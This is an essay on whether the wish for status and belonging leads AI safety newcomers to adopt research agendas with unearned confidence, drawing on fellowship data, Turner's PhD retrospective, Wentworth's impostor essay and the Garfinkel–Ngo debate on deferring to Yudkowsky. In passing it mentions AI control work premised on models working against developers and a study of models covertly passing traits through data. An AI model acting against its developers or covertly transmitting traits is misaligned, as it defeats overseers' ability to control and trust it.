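# Status and belonging as causes of agenda imitation in AI safety research

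## Research agendas, status and belonging in AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its researchers worry most about loss of human control or human extinction. They disagree about where the danger comes from, and so about what to work on. Most of them work within a *research agenda*, a programme of work with its own account of the problem, methods and vocabulary. People in the field often complain that newcomers take up a prominent agenda because it wins approval, and then are more confident in it than their own reasons justify. There is little direct evidence for this complaint, and most of it is testimony from people describing themselves or their friends.

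Suppose a physics graduate comes to Berkeley for a twelve-week mentorship programme. The mentor works on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network computes by examining its internals. The fellows share an office, meals and housing, and every week there are parties, game nights or hikes. MATS (2026), a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, describes its programme in similar terms. By the fifth week the graduate talks fluently about features and circuits, and argues over dinner that nobody can trust an AI system without reading its internals. But when a visitor asks which experimental result would count against that view, the graduate can't name one.

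The graduate is hypothetical, but *The Seeker's Game*, a collection of anonymised accounts from Berkeley in 2023, describes a real welcome of this kind. A newcomer given the name Romeo spends the first week of such a programme feeling that they have finally come home.

The missing answer could have several explanations. Perhaps the graduate wanted to fit in and adopted the view without much thought. The mentor may have a good record, in which case the graduate may have sensibly trusted the mentor's judgment. Or the graduate may have private doubts and not have wanted to voice them in front of colleagues. Five weeks may also have been too little time to work out an answer.

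### Agendas and the people who work on them

Mechanistic interpretability is one of the larger agendas. Agent foundations, a much smaller one, is mathematical work on what it means for any system to have goals, hold beliefs and make decisions. AI control researchers assume that a model might be working against its developers, and look for monitoring and restrictions that would work even then. Evaluations researchers build tests of what models can do and are inclined to do, focusing mainly on dangerous capabilities and behavior.

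A research agenda includes claims as well as a topic. Someone who takes up interpretability accepts, at least implicitly, that researchers can learn to read a network's internals well enough, and soon enough, for it to matter. Someone who takes up AI control accepts that developers can get useful work out of a model they do not trust. Either claim could be false. A researcher who has worked through one of these claims using their own model of the problem has an *inside view* of it. A researcher who accepts the claim because someone they judge more reliable holds it is practising *deference*. *Agenda imitation* is taking up an agenda's topics, terms and claims because others hold them, without having worked through the reasons. The term applies whatever the motive, and covers both a person who defers to an expert and a person who wants the expert's friends to like them.

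AI safety is a small field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates its size at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from about 400 in 2022, with some 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and other non-technical work. These are rough figures, which the author guessed intuitively after looking at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and published output. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had risen since the previous edition, and inferred that the current count might be low by 50 to 100 per cent. The author attributed part of the rise to a change of model.

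Adding up the technical organisations on that list by category gives about 122 full-time equivalents in interpretability, 100 in evaluations, 11 in AI control, and 8 at the agent-foundations organisations still active. These sums are rougher than the total because the list gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 of the researchers it credits to Anthropic count as interpretability.

### How people get in

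Some people enter the AI safety community by writing. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community (people who meet online and in person to try to reason better), has become a gathering place for alignment researchers. A more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, admits people only after they have gained "significant trust" from existing members. A job in alignment research is not enough to qualify, and people usually earn this trust by posting good alignment work on LessWrong.

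The mentorship programmes are now a main way into the field. MATS (2026) has moved to three cohorts a year, with the latest scheduled for 28 September to 4 December 2026, mainly in Berkeley and London. AI companies have also started their own programmes. Fellows at Anthropic have studied, among other things, how one model can pass its traits to another through data that looks unrelated, and OpenAI (2026) scheduled a pilot safety fellowship from September 2026 to February 2027. Many entrants then end up in a *hub*, a place where many AI safety researchers work and socialise together, such as the shared offices in Berkeley and London.

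AI safety fellowships accept few applicants. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026), 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort. Of these, 1,991 passed an initial screen, 804 reached the stage at which mentors' research streams review applicants, and 126 (5.7 per cent) received offers. Pivotal Research, which runs a smaller fellowship, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3 per cent and the range for similar programmes at 1 to 5 per cent.

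Under this system, a newcomer often first encounters the field through a mentor who holds one agenda. At MATS, applicants who get far enough choose particular streams, and each stream ranks its own candidates. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026) sorts the projects offered at four fellowships by theme. Garg treats each project as a bet by senior people about where to train the next researchers. If that is right, the newcomer joins a research direction that someone else has already chosen. Apprenticeship works this way in most sciences, and there is nothing sinister about it, but newcomers can commit to an agenda well before they have a chance to compare it with others.

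### Status, prestige and approval

*Status* is a person's rank in the eyes of a group. *Prestige* is status that others grant freely, out of respect for skill or knowledge. A manager whom staff obey only because they fear being fired has status without prestige. *Status signalling* is saying or doing something partly to change one's status. For example, a researcher can use a technical term both because it is the right term and because it sounds good, and may not know how much each reason contributed.

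Social psychologists distinguish two reasons people conform. *Informational influence* is conforming because others' behaviour seems to be evidence of what is true. For example, a graduate notices that five experienced researchers have all chosen interpretability over better-paid work, concludes that they probably know something, and chooses it too. *Normative influence* is conforming to be accepted or to avoid disapproval, as when the graduate thinks a claim at dinner is weak but nods because everybody else is nodding. A rough test is whether the person would still have reason to conform in private. The researchers' example would be equally good evidence if they never learned of the graduate's choice, but the graduate would gain no approval by nodding if nobody could see it.

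The complaint about agenda imitation concerns normative influence. Informational influence matters mainly as the rival explanation, because a field of researchers sensibly learning from more capable colleagues would look, from a distance, much like one of researchers trying to please them.

The desire for esteem and belonging is also distinct from financial incentives. A researcher might praise an agenda to get a grant from a funder who likes it, an incentive common to all grant-funded fields. The claim about status is that researchers would conform even if their salaries were secure, because they want admired colleagues to think well of them and want to remain part of the group. The two motives call for different remedies, since long, unconditional funding would weaken the financial motive but might not affect the desire for esteem.

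Status and belonging are very hard to tell apart in practice, because in AI safety the same people often confer both. Transformer describes funders and researchers living and working in the same handful of buildings, with friendships and romances running across organisations. Admission to MATS also mixes the two motives. For applicants to its empirical track, MATS computed a score in which research skills counted for half, and it multiplied that half by 1.0, 0.85 or 0.6 depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams they wanted. An applicant from a distant field could therefore reach at most 80 per cent of the maximum score. *MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026) also reports that references from AI safety organisations predicted selection better than any other type of reference.

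There are good reasons for both practices, because relevant experience matters and people inside the field may be better judges of who can do the work. But both practices also mean that a good reputation among insiders brings money and opportunities, so a researcher who seeks that reputation may want it for its own sake or for what it brings. *The Seeker's Game* describes a young researcher, called Brutus, who minds not being invited to parties given by the people he competes with for opportunities, and who worries that he is steering towards prestige without meaning to. He may not know whether he is more afraid of being left out socially or of losing opportunities.

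### What makes conviction unearned

*Unearned conviction* is confidence greater than a person's own reasons and well-founded trust in others can support. The definition includes trust because most of what anybody knows comes from other people. Someone who has never read an epidemiological paper can rightly be very sure that smoking causes cancer, because many competent people have checked, so that confidence is in one sense earned.

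Trusting a mentor's judgement about an agenda does not justify a researcher in believing that they understand the reasons for it. The graduate in Berkeley may be justified in saying, "My mentor thinks interpretability is the best bet, and my mentor has good judgement about these things," but not in adding, "I can see why it is the best bet." The visitor's question casts doubt only on the second claim. A person can slip from the first claim to the second without noticing, especially after some weeks of repeating the mentor's arguments in the mentor's vocabulary.

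How much trust is well-founded is harder to judge here than in the case of smoking. Much AI safety research is aimed at systems more capable than any now in use, so researchers find out late, if ever, whether an agenda was the right one. A mentor may have an excellent record of publishing sound experiments but almost no record of judging whether a line of work will make future systems safe. The number of colleagues who hold a view can also mislead, because ten who all took it from the same essay provide little more evidence than the essay itself.

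Working on an agenda does not require much conviction either. In *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), Alex Turner recalls giving a colleague's new theory about a 5 per cent chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He decided that this was enough to justify risking some of his reputation to get others to read it. That is a legitimate bet, with its odds stated openly. The problem arises when someone works on an idea with a 5 per cent chance of success and comes to feel as if the chance were 60 per cent.

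No instrument measures how much confidence a person's reasons support, so a judgement that someone's conviction is unearned depends partly on the judge's own opinion of the agenda. Critics who think agent foundations is hopeless will tend to find its adherents overconfident, and the adherents will think the same of them. The graduate's failure to say what would count against the agenda is better evidence than most, because it does not depend on whether the agenda is any good. But it is mainly evidence of limited understanding, and it suggests excess confidence only if the graduate has no good grounds for trusting the mentor.

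### Four views and three questions

People who have thought about agenda imitation in AI safety hold roughly four views of it.

1. Status-seeking produces unearned conviction: researchers adopt the agendas of people whose esteem they want and end up sure of them, much as Turner describes reading through a "status lens" and gliding over the confusing parts of whatever a high-status person had written.
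2. Copying admired researchers is mostly sound learning, because prestige tends to go to people who are good at the work, and a beginner who finds an expert confusing has usually misread the expert.
3. People stay silent rather than come to believe, which can leave a group in *pluralistic ignorance*, a state in which many people privately doubt a view but each thinks the others accept it; *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with experts, found the field more split than an outsider might infer.
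4. Shared offices, workshops and closed networks create the pressure, by making the same few people one's colleagues, friends, referees and funders.

Some of these views are compatible. The pressure could come from offices and networks whether it changes what people believe or only what they say.

The views differ on three questions. One is whether people who profess an agenda come to believe in it. If they do, the graduate who nods along at dinner in June may sincerely believe in the agenda by August. If they don't, some researchers have hidden doubts that an anonymous survey could reveal, and the damage is mostly to public discussion.

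The effect of imitation depends partly on whether prestige reflects merit. When it does, imitation passes good judgement on to beginners, and wanting to be like admired people is useful even if the motive is vanity. Otherwise, imitation spreads whatever those people happen to favour. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, makes roughly this charge when he attributes the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability to the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers, as Transformer reports.

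The last question is whether anything reduces the pressure. If hubs create it, researchers who work elsewhere or keep friends outside the field should feel less of it. If it comes from caring what admired colleagues think, researchers will feel it wherever they can follow those colleagues online, and changing offices will do little to reduce it.

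## The view that status-seeking produces unearned conviction

On this view, the wish for approval changes what researchers believe as well as what they say, and they seldom notice it. Alex Turner's retrospective on his PhD is the fullest account by someone who thinks this happened to them.

### What the wish for respect did to Turner's work

Turner's PhD went well by ordinary academic standards. He studied how to penalise AI systems for having large effects on their surroundings, and why they might tend to seek power. Two of his papers earned spotlights at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. But when he had finished his dissertation, in 2022, he wrote first about his mistakes, several of which concerned how he measured up to other people.

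He had wanted to be more like Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano, prominent alignment researchers who seemed to know a lot about everything from general relativity to information theory. So he studied analysis, geometry and topology. He was curious about the answers, but he also felt "in the red" until he could meet other thinkers at their level. He therefore chose what to study partly by what people he admired already knew, when he could have started from a question about alignment and learned what it required. He noticed this only in 2021. He thinks he could have caught it in 2018, but a list of prerequisites gave him a clear way to improve, and he would have felt adrift without one. So status was only part of his motive, and he is still proud of learning the mathematics.

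Turner also tried to seem smart and hard to criticise. He started out insecure about his credentials and decided to become respected first, a reasonable plan for a beginner, because other people's feedback was then a better guide than his own taste. But he still wanted respect after that reason no longer applied, and he worried about upvotes, winning arguments, and harsh criticism of his posts in the comments. In that frame of mind, he says, he would have delayed publicising a promising but incomplete idea until he had filled every gap, and would have called the delay prudent.

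Turner eventually gave Quintin Pope's idea a 5 per cent chance of leading fairly directly to a solution. Pope had asked why neuroscientists don't wirehead themselves, that is, directly stimulate their own brains' reward systems. Evolution can hardly have prepared them for that option, yet they mostly don't want it, so perhaps human values generalise in a way that AI developers could learn from. After a few days Turner realised that he intuitively expected Pope to be broadly right, but wasn't letting himself think so because it would be "Insufficiently Skeptical" to believe that anybody could solve alignment.

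This episode is the strongest support for the view in Turner's account, because nobody else could see the thought he was suppressing. If the fear of looking naive was steering his private thoughts, the pressure was affecting more than what he said. It made him too doubtful of an unfashionable idea, which is not quite the same as being too sure of a fashionable one, although the two are close if his colleagues respected pessimism. He also noticed what he was doing within days, so he had not suppressed the thought very deeply.

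When Turner read through his "status lens", he assumed any confusion was his own fault. He would have agreed, if asked, that such modesty is unproductive, but it never occurred to him that a respected person had said something obviously wrong. Confusion is often the first sign of a gap in an argument, so a reader who always blames himself will miss the gap and accept the conclusion, feeling that he has followed the reasoning. After dropping the habit, Turner read in an account of Pavlov's experiments that dogs are hard-wired to salivate at food. He doubted it, and in about eight minutes he found Pavlov's own lectures, which describe how a colleague showed bread or meat to puppies raised only on milk, and they did not salivate.

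Other mistakes on Turner's list have less to do with status. In 2019 Daniel Filan, a fellow researcher, suggested that Turner map out the alignment problem from end to end. Turner found the idea uncomfortable and went on proving theorems, which felt good. He now thinks he should have left his main topics much earlier, and calls the method he developed for penalising side effects pointless for aligning very capable systems.

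Then, when Pope's work gave him a new reason for hope, he abruptly lost faith in several older approaches, though he had learned of no specific evidence against them. He suspects he had been clinging to them because he couldn't face how confused he was. If so, his conviction was unearned, but it came from fear and had little to do with approval. His enthusiasm for the new theory may also have made the old ones look worse than they were.

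### Playing the part

Turner was writing about himself. In *Inside Views, Impostor Syndrome, and the Great LARP* (2023), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, claims that the typical person in most fields is doing something at work like a LARP, a live action role-playing game in which players act out characters. He also thinks that people who feel like impostors are usually right.

Wentworth's example of someone who isn't playing a part is Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning. Bengio has a model of what the important questions are and what stands in the way of answering them, so he can tell whether a proposal asks the wrong question or will run into a known barrier. Wentworth contrasts him with the median person in machine learning, who installs some libraries, loads a trained network and fiddles with it, and who judges proposals by shallow rules such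 as "make it bigger". Wentworth is describing people in machine learning generally and does not single out alignment researchers.

The argument doesn't require Bengio's models to be correct. Wentworth compares two people bumping around a dark room. One remembers each spot where they hit something, and keeps hitting the same wall in new places. The other guesses that there is a wall and where it runs. The guess may be wrong, but the second person can use the next bump to correct it. Having such a guess is close to having an inside view, and a graduate with a similar model of interpretability could have answered the visitor's question in Berkeley.

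People can do well without such a model. Wentworth's grandfather, an estate agent, was shocked when his grandson asked why clients chose him over somebody else, because he had never considered it. On reflection, he realized that many had come to him through town events and local politics. He had largely given these up as he got older, which explained why business was slow. He had known from his success that something worked, but not what. According to Wentworth, a field can make progress in this way if there are plenty of easy discoveries left and people find out quickly which of their attempts succeeded. He doesn't apply the point to alignment in the post, but feedback there is so slow that playing the part should hurt an alignment researcher more than an estate agent.

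Wentworth objects to people pretending to have models they haven't built. He would like them to say that they are still building their models, and then build them. But people with a qualification are expected to have models already, and pretending is a good strategy because only the few who know what they are doing can spot those who don't.

Turner asked in the comments what observations lay behind the claim about the median person, adding that he wasn't particularly sceptical. Wentworth answered that it was mostly an overall sense from years of dealing with people in the field, and tried to illustrate it with an example. Training a network means adjusting its settings step by step to reduce its errors, like walking downhill. Suppose a training run is going badly, and one person thinks it is stuck in a dip that isn't the lowest point. They can do little to check this except start again from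 somewhere else. Another person thinks the landscape is full of long, thin valleys, where progress along the floor is very slow. They can estimate the valley's shape, switch to a method suited to that shape, or look for steps that zigzag from side to side, and these checks should all agree if they are right. Wentworth considers the valley theory the better kind of model, whether or not it is true, because it makes many connected predictions about what is going on inside.

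He said he had looked for models of this kind in course syllabuses, papers, blog posts and CVs, and in conversations, including some at MATS and at the Lightcone office, a workspace in Berkeley. His impression is informed, but it rests on one person's judgment, including his judgment of what counts as a model.

Another commenter, Nathaniel Monson, had spent about six months in the group meetings of a leading machine learning professor who always wanted to see whether a model could be made to do something but was never very interested in why. Monson still thought him exceptionally good at research. Thomas Kwa, also commenting, was more doubtful. He had seen many papers at ICML, another large machine learning conference, that had deep models behind them, probably well over 5 per cent. He suggested that researchers often have models but sensibly trust experiments more. Wentworth replied that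 10 to 20 per cent sounded about right and that he had only meant the median.

Another commenter thought that impostor feelings come from comparison. This person didn't mind not knowing something until they met somebody who knew a lot about it. If that is typical, the feeling depends more on how people compare with those around them than on how much they understand, and is poor evidence that they are impostors. Turner's sense of debt to Yudkowsky and Christiano looks very much like this.

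Wentworth's argument is also hard to use as an explanation of unearned conviction, because his impostors feign their confidence. He thinks they are better off than people who never realise how little they understand. The pretence would lead to conviction only if the impostors came to believe it, and whether people do that is a question for experiments on self-persuasion.

### When respected people define good work

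A contributor to LessWrong has described how imitation could sustain itself in alignment research. If nobody is very good at telling which alignment research is valuable, people will tend to call research good when high-status researchers think it is good. Newcomers then gain status by doing work that fits this definition and holding beliefs that match those of high-status researchers. Those who succeed become high-status researchers themselves and apply the same definition to the next newcomers.

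Nobody in this loop has to be cynical, because trying to do good research feels much the same as trying to do research that others recognise as good. If the people at the top have good judgement, the two aims lead to the same work. The loop does harm when the people at the top are wrong, because those who might have noticed have either changed their minds to fit in or failed to gain enough status for anybody to listen. The contributor suggested competitions in which assessors compare anonymous proposals point by point, so that they couldn't rely on the author's reputation.

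The same contributor quotes later remarks by Turner, who thinks the alignment community has been through something like this. He suspects, with what he calls medium confidence, that "taking ideas seriously", a virtue among rationalists, has often meant changing one's life to suit powerful people's goals or popular trends. He also describes several times when he persuaded someone of one claim, and then that it implied a second, unpopular claim, but the person still rejected the second. Conformity could explain this, but a listener who finds a conclusion very implausible also has good reason to doubt the premises, and Turner's description doesn't let a reader tell which happened.

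Newcomers sometimes anticipate the danger. In December 2022, Shoshannah Tekofsky had just received a grant to study alignment and was unsure whether she was the right person for it. In *Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies* (2022), she compares her position with that of Nicholas Perry, an earnest vegan who posted violin videos that almost no one watched. When Perry gave up veganism for his health, he filmed the first meal. Viewers liked it and urged him to eat more. He ate more and more, gained a lot of weight, and in Tekofsky's telling ended up caring about neither the violin nor his health.

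In *audience capture*, a performer's values shift, one small reward at a time, towards whatever the audience approves of. Tekofsky worried that approval on LessWrong could do the same to a new researcher, who would find its influence very hard to notice. This differs a little from copying one's heroes, because the approval can come from anyone who can vote.

Tekofsky also roughly estimated a beginner's odds. If she followed established paths, she guessed she would have an 80 per cent chance of doing useful work that others were already doing, and a 1 per cent chance of finding something useful and new. If she looked for unexplored paths, each of those chances would be about 10 per cent, and she would have a 60 per cent chance of reaching a dead end that nobody had explored. She says the figures reveal more about her own mind than about the world. Still, they show why a newcomer who needs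 approval soon might join an existing agenda even while believing the field needs new ones. She chose to explore, and promised to publish her confusions and work in progress. Her essay describes a worry she had when starting her studies, not an observed case of capture.

*We can all be high status* describes "low status convulsions", a state in which people keep trying to fix and improve themselves so that one day they will impress others enough to be heard, alongside Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson and Nate Soares. They volunteer, wonder whether better grades would get them invited with the popular people, and consider writing LessWrong posts for the upvotes. They ultimately want to be seen and to have a say in their own social surroundings, so the wish to belong is at least as strong as the wish to rank highly. The account describes effort and misery, but doesn't show that anybody came to believe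 an agenda's claims as a result.

### Deference to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky's readers are an obvious place to look for overconfidence caused by admiration in AI safety. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and popularise the idea that misaligned AI could destroy humanity. In spring 2022 Yudkowsky published an essay known as "Death with Dignity", which treated that outcome as almost certain. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has spent a long time on the subject.

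Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, based this on Yudkowsky's record. In 1999, aged about twenty, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result. In 2001 he thought his own small team might build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Hanson, he described a scenario in which a small group with little computing power would find a few deep insights and build a program that rewrote itself and quickly transformed the world. Garfinkel thought this had aged badly because AI progress had required enormous computing power and data. He described his examples as cherry-picked and said a full survey would reflect better on Yudkowsky. He also noted that Yudkowsky doesn't ask anyone to defer to him and has often warned against it.

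Garfinkel's best evidence that people were deferring anyway is the reaction to Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity". He later argued that it contained no significant new arguments, and said he couldn't imagine a similar essay by another writer having nearly as much effect. If so, readers were responding to the fact that Yudkowsky believed it. Garfinkel thinks people drift towards the views of anyone they greatly respect, usually without choosing to. He was especially worried about newcomers, who may not know how widely opinion varies, and about "deference cascades", in which people adopt the views of others who were themselves deferring.

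One commenter on the post made a similar complaint about the estimate that humanity has about a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century. The commenter said that people repeat the figure because it came from the philosopher Toby Ord, who is credible, and that nobody has direct arguments for it.

All of this can happen without anyone seeking status. If a person who has thought about a danger for twenty years announces that he has lost hope, the announcement is evidence, even without a new argument. Garfinkel accepts this and calls deference natural and rational for people new to a subject. The conviction is unearned only if readers changed their beliefs more than Yudkowsky's reliability justifies, so the dispute is about how reliable he is.

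The main reply came from Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, who agreed that a number of people were relying too heavily on Yudkowsky but thought Garfinkel's remedy was wrong. Ngo wrote that for somebody who breaks new ground, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and argued that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made large claims. The effective altruism community, a movement devoted to doing the most good with limited resources, had moved strongly towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, and Ngo thought this counted more in his favour than a few bad forecasts counted against him. He advised deferring to Yudkowsky on which ideas deserve attention while discounting his exact probabilities. Ngo also thought that questions of deference are so closely tied to status that, without great care, a post like Garfinkel's in effect becomes just a call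 to lower one man's status.

Garfinkel answered that an unusually original thinker does not necessarily make unusually accurate estimates. The first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, and may be attached to it. But he conceded that he had not properly weighed Yudkowsky's strengths against his errors, and that he should have either defended his own overall conclusion or dropped it.

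Ngo and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, then argued about whether copied confidence does much damage. Ngo gave an example in which Yudkowsky is 90 per cent sure of the claims behind a research programme and everybody else is 10 per cent sure. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure to allow for overconfidence, and gives the result 30 per cent of the weight, arrives at 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.10, or about 20 per cent. This only doubles the programme's apparent value, which rarely changes a decision about a grant.

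Shah pointed to work on preventing pandemics that could cause extinction. Anyone who adopts a 99.99 per cent probability of doom from AI should think that such work matters in only one future out of 10,000, and so divide its value by 10,000. Someone who puts the probability below one half should divide it by less than two. Other commenters doubted that Yudkowsky's considered estimate was as high as 99.99 per cent. Ngo's example assumes that people correct for overconfidence before deferring, which readers who defer without noticing are unlikely to do.

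### The pull of outside prestige

The argument came up again in August 2026 under the second of Ngo's retrospective posts, which criticises the way alignment researchers came to help AI companies build more capable systems. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, wrote that people want status, money and power, and that their desires and beliefs aren't cleanly separate. They invent justifications, and the beliefs they haven't put into words start to shift too. Kulveit thinks high intelligence doesn't help, because it produces cleverer justifications.

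Wentworth almost certainly wrote the reply, since its writer uses the first person to correct what Kulveit had just said about how "John" deals with such incentives. Wentworth agreed that this is true of most people, but he tries to notice when a *status gradient*, the direction of more prestige, is pulling on him, and treats it as a trap. He thinks people who follow the gradient are promised power and prestige but mostly end up with less of both, especially in the long run.

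He was talking about mainstream status, the kind that comes with a job at a famous company. This differs from the respect of senior people on LessWrong, and the two can conflict. In the same discussion, one commenter said that early employees of AI companies get far more respect in the community than people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that among the people around him, working for such a company counts heavily against someone. Both may be right about their own circles. But if a researcher can gain status either by joining a company or by refusing to, an observer can explain either choice afterwards as status-seeking.

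A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum has objected to status explanations in general, saying that writers on LessWrong constantly invoke status without defining it or citing research, and that it works as a magic word that can explain anything. The critic also doubted that status gradients exist. Another commenter under Ngo's post thought the psychological explanation unnecessary, because people who believe that safety-minded researchers should be the ones building AI have an argument for taking those jobs, and that argument may be what persuaded them. To answer such objections, someone who holds this view would have to say in advance whose approval a particular researcher wants and which belief that desire should produce.

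### Looking back without a comparison

Turner's testimony is more specific than this, since he names the people he admired and says what he did as a result. But he was looking back after changing his mind. He dates four of his realisations to the same spring when he took up Pope's theory, so a single change of outlook may have affected his memory of several years of work. Researchers have no reason to write such an account if they adopted an agenda for approval and are still happy with it, or if they copied an admired colleague and turned out to be right. LessWrong also selected Turner's post for its curated podcast. In a community that respects people for admitting error, a researcher can gain status by describing how status misled them, so a reader can't assume that Turner lost anything by admitting it.

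The larger problem is that these accounts have no comparison group. To show that seeking approval makes researchers overconfident, someone would have to compare researchers who strongly want approval with those who hardly want it, and find that the first group is more overconfident. It isn't obvious that they would be. If Garfinkel is right about the early forecasts, Yudkowsky was badly overconfident in his twenties about ideas he had largely worked out for himself.

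## The view that copying admired researchers is mostly sound learning

Beginners have to learn from somebody, and they usually can't tell who is best at the work. On this view, newcomers to AI safety copy admired researchers because those researchers mostly know more, and wanting to please them helps the newcomers learn.

### Why people grant respect

*The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001) tries to explain why people defer to others who can't force them to. Chimpanzees submit to stronger chimpanzees and avoid them when they can, whereas people seek out those they admire, watch them closely and do them favours, often for no obvious return. Henrich and Gil-White proposed that the admirers get information in return.

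Chellappoo (2020), in *Rethinking prestige bias*, sets out their argument. Suppose some members of a group can judge roughly who hunts well, and they do better by copying the good hunters. To copy a hunter they need to be close enough to watch, and the hunter can send them away, so they offer respect, gifts and exemptions from burdensome rules in exchange for access. Eventually the best hunters have the most admirers. Newcomers can then choose whom to copy by seeing whom everybody else follows, which is faster than comparing hunters directly because even a very good hunter can go a long time without a large kill.

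The newcomer doesn't know which of the hunter's habits matter either. Success could depend on making good bows, tracking, or even sleeping well. Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) explain in *Prestige-biased social learning* that it can therefore be useful to copy everything, even if the newcomer sometimes copies the hunter's lucky charm as well.

If the theory is right, wanting to please someone can help a person learn from them. A fellow who laughs at a mentor's jokes may only want to be liked, but may also get an extra hour of the mentor's time and hear things the mentor has never written down. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite a study of students doing research projects in groups of four. Students who thought they had little expertise gave more help to the members they saw as experts, and this exchange was associated with better results. But Jiménez and Mesoudi note that when many people defer to the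 same person, each can expect little access in return. Deferring therefore makes more sense with a mentor one sees in person than with a famous researcher whom thousands admire online.

### When people copy the prestigious

Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020), in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, tested the theory with an online quiz taken by 269 people in groups of about ten. On each of 100 questions, a player could answer alone or copy another player. During the first 40 questions, players who chose to copy saw the other players' scores in some groups and only random ID numbers in the rest. For the last 60, they could choose to see either how often others had copied each player earlier, which was the experiment's measure of prestige, or a different piece of information.

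Players mostly used prestige when it carried information and they had nothing better. They clearly preferred the prestige record to ID numbers when the earlier copying had followed scores, but they preferred the scores themselves when they could see them. When the earlier copying had followed only ID numbers, the estimate leaned towards the prestige record but was too uncertain to show a preference.

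Many players hardly copied at all, and 68 of the 225 who finished never did. Yet in the groups with useful information, those who copied more tended to score higher. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people can't help imitating. But the players were anonymous strangers who had nothing to gain from one another's approval, so the experiment can't show what they would have done if they had shared an office.

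An earlier experiment by Atkisson and colleagues is less reassuring. According to Jiménez and Mesoudi's review, players designed virtual arrowheads and could see how long other people had supposedly spent looking at each design. These viewing times were unrelated to success, yet players relied on them just as much when real scores appeared in the final part of the game. This may be because they had already practised for two rounds with only the viewing times. The review describes the overall evidence for prestige-based copying as mixed.

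People might also trust someone on subjects outside that person's expertise. Henrich and Gil-White wrote that someone who admires a person's computer skills need not admire a good hockey player, but also that prestigious people are influential "even beyond their domain of expertise". In *Trusting the experts*, Brand, Mesoudi and Morgan (2021) ran the quiz again with 397 people and four topics: geography, art, languages and guessing weights. Players most wanted to know whom others had copied on the same topic, followed by the record for all topics together, the record for a different topic, and finally a random number. Using the record for a different topic was reasonable because people who did well on one topic tended to do fairly well on the others.

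The quiz was easier than choosing a mentor because it labelled its topics. Brand and colleagues suggest that someone unfamiliar with science might see a physicist and a biologist simply as scientists, and ask the biologist about physics. A newcomer to AI safety could likewise mistake skill at running experiments for good judgement about agendas.

Chellappoo doubts that people have any special tendency to copy the prestigious. Two studies are often cited as evidence for one, but people might have behaved the same way if they were just working out who could help them reach a goal. This criticism does little to weaken the case for copying in research, and if anything strengthens it, because people who deliberately choose whom to copy can stop when the choice turns out badly.

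### Adopting a framework before understanding it

Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, earlier learned much of the subject from Chris Olah at Anthropic. While at Anthropic, Nanda wrote that one of his top priorities was to absorb as many of Olah's conceptual frameworks as possible. He thinks a mentor gives a student a framework for the many small decisions in research. The student slowly absorbs it through the mentor's corrections and later adds to it. So students use the framework long before they could defend it.

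Nanda compares this with a PhD, which takes three to six years and gives someone an expert's view of one small area. He thinks the question of whether AI threatens human existence is much harder than most thesis topics. The graduate in Berkeley who couldn't answer the visitor was in week five, which is 2 or 3 per cent of the way through a PhD.

He also gives a reason to commit to a view without believing it. If ten good researchers all believe different things and a newcomer has no reason to prefer any of them, the newcomer should give each a 10 per cent chance of being right. But a newcomer who picks one at random, adopts that person's views completely and works on their agenda will get much more research done than one who keeps all ten in mind. Someone following this advice would spend all day acting as if convinced of a view they thought was probably wrong, and a visitor at dinner could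 easily mistake this for unearned conviction.

The newcomer could make the same mistake. Nanda tries to avoid it by keeping the beliefs he forms from his own models and intuitions separate from those he holds after taking other people's views into account. This also guards against the deference cascades that worried Garfinkel. If Nanda works on something only because Alice thinks it matters, Bob may see two believers and join them, and Charlie may then see three.

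Wentworth tried to teach a similar separation to about a dozen people at MATS. They spent two days learning to predict what he would say about a research idea, and a third day doing the same with Yudkowsky. One commenter thought the field had probably suffered from too many people carrying around an imagined Yudkowsky who pushed them to think in a crude version of his terms. Wentworth replied that when he objected to something, participants sometimes answered that their model of him had already predicted the objection. They had evidently learned to predict it without agreeing with it. He accepted that this wasn't quite direct evidence that they had kept their own ways of thinking.

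Many apprentices will probably fail to keep a mentor's views at this distance and will be too sure of them for a while. This may not matter much if the overconfidence fades. Nanda says it is very hard to work on something one doesn't believe in, so a student who believes too much may work harder, and may come to know the framework well enough to find its faults. But nobody seems to have followed new researchers for several years to see whether their overconfidence fades, so the idea that it is temporary is a hopeful guess.

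A commenter on Turner's PhD retrospective defended deference more bluntly, writing that for beginners "wanting to impress the teacher really does work pretty well". The commenter thought that alignment research must by now have some established knowledge and that the well-known people probably have it, so trying to catch up with them is a good way to learn it. Early in the commenter's own PhD, being confused by a paper or talk usually meant having misunderstood it. Later, it more often meant that the other person had made a mistake. On this view, a good education should lead people to defer less as they gain experience.

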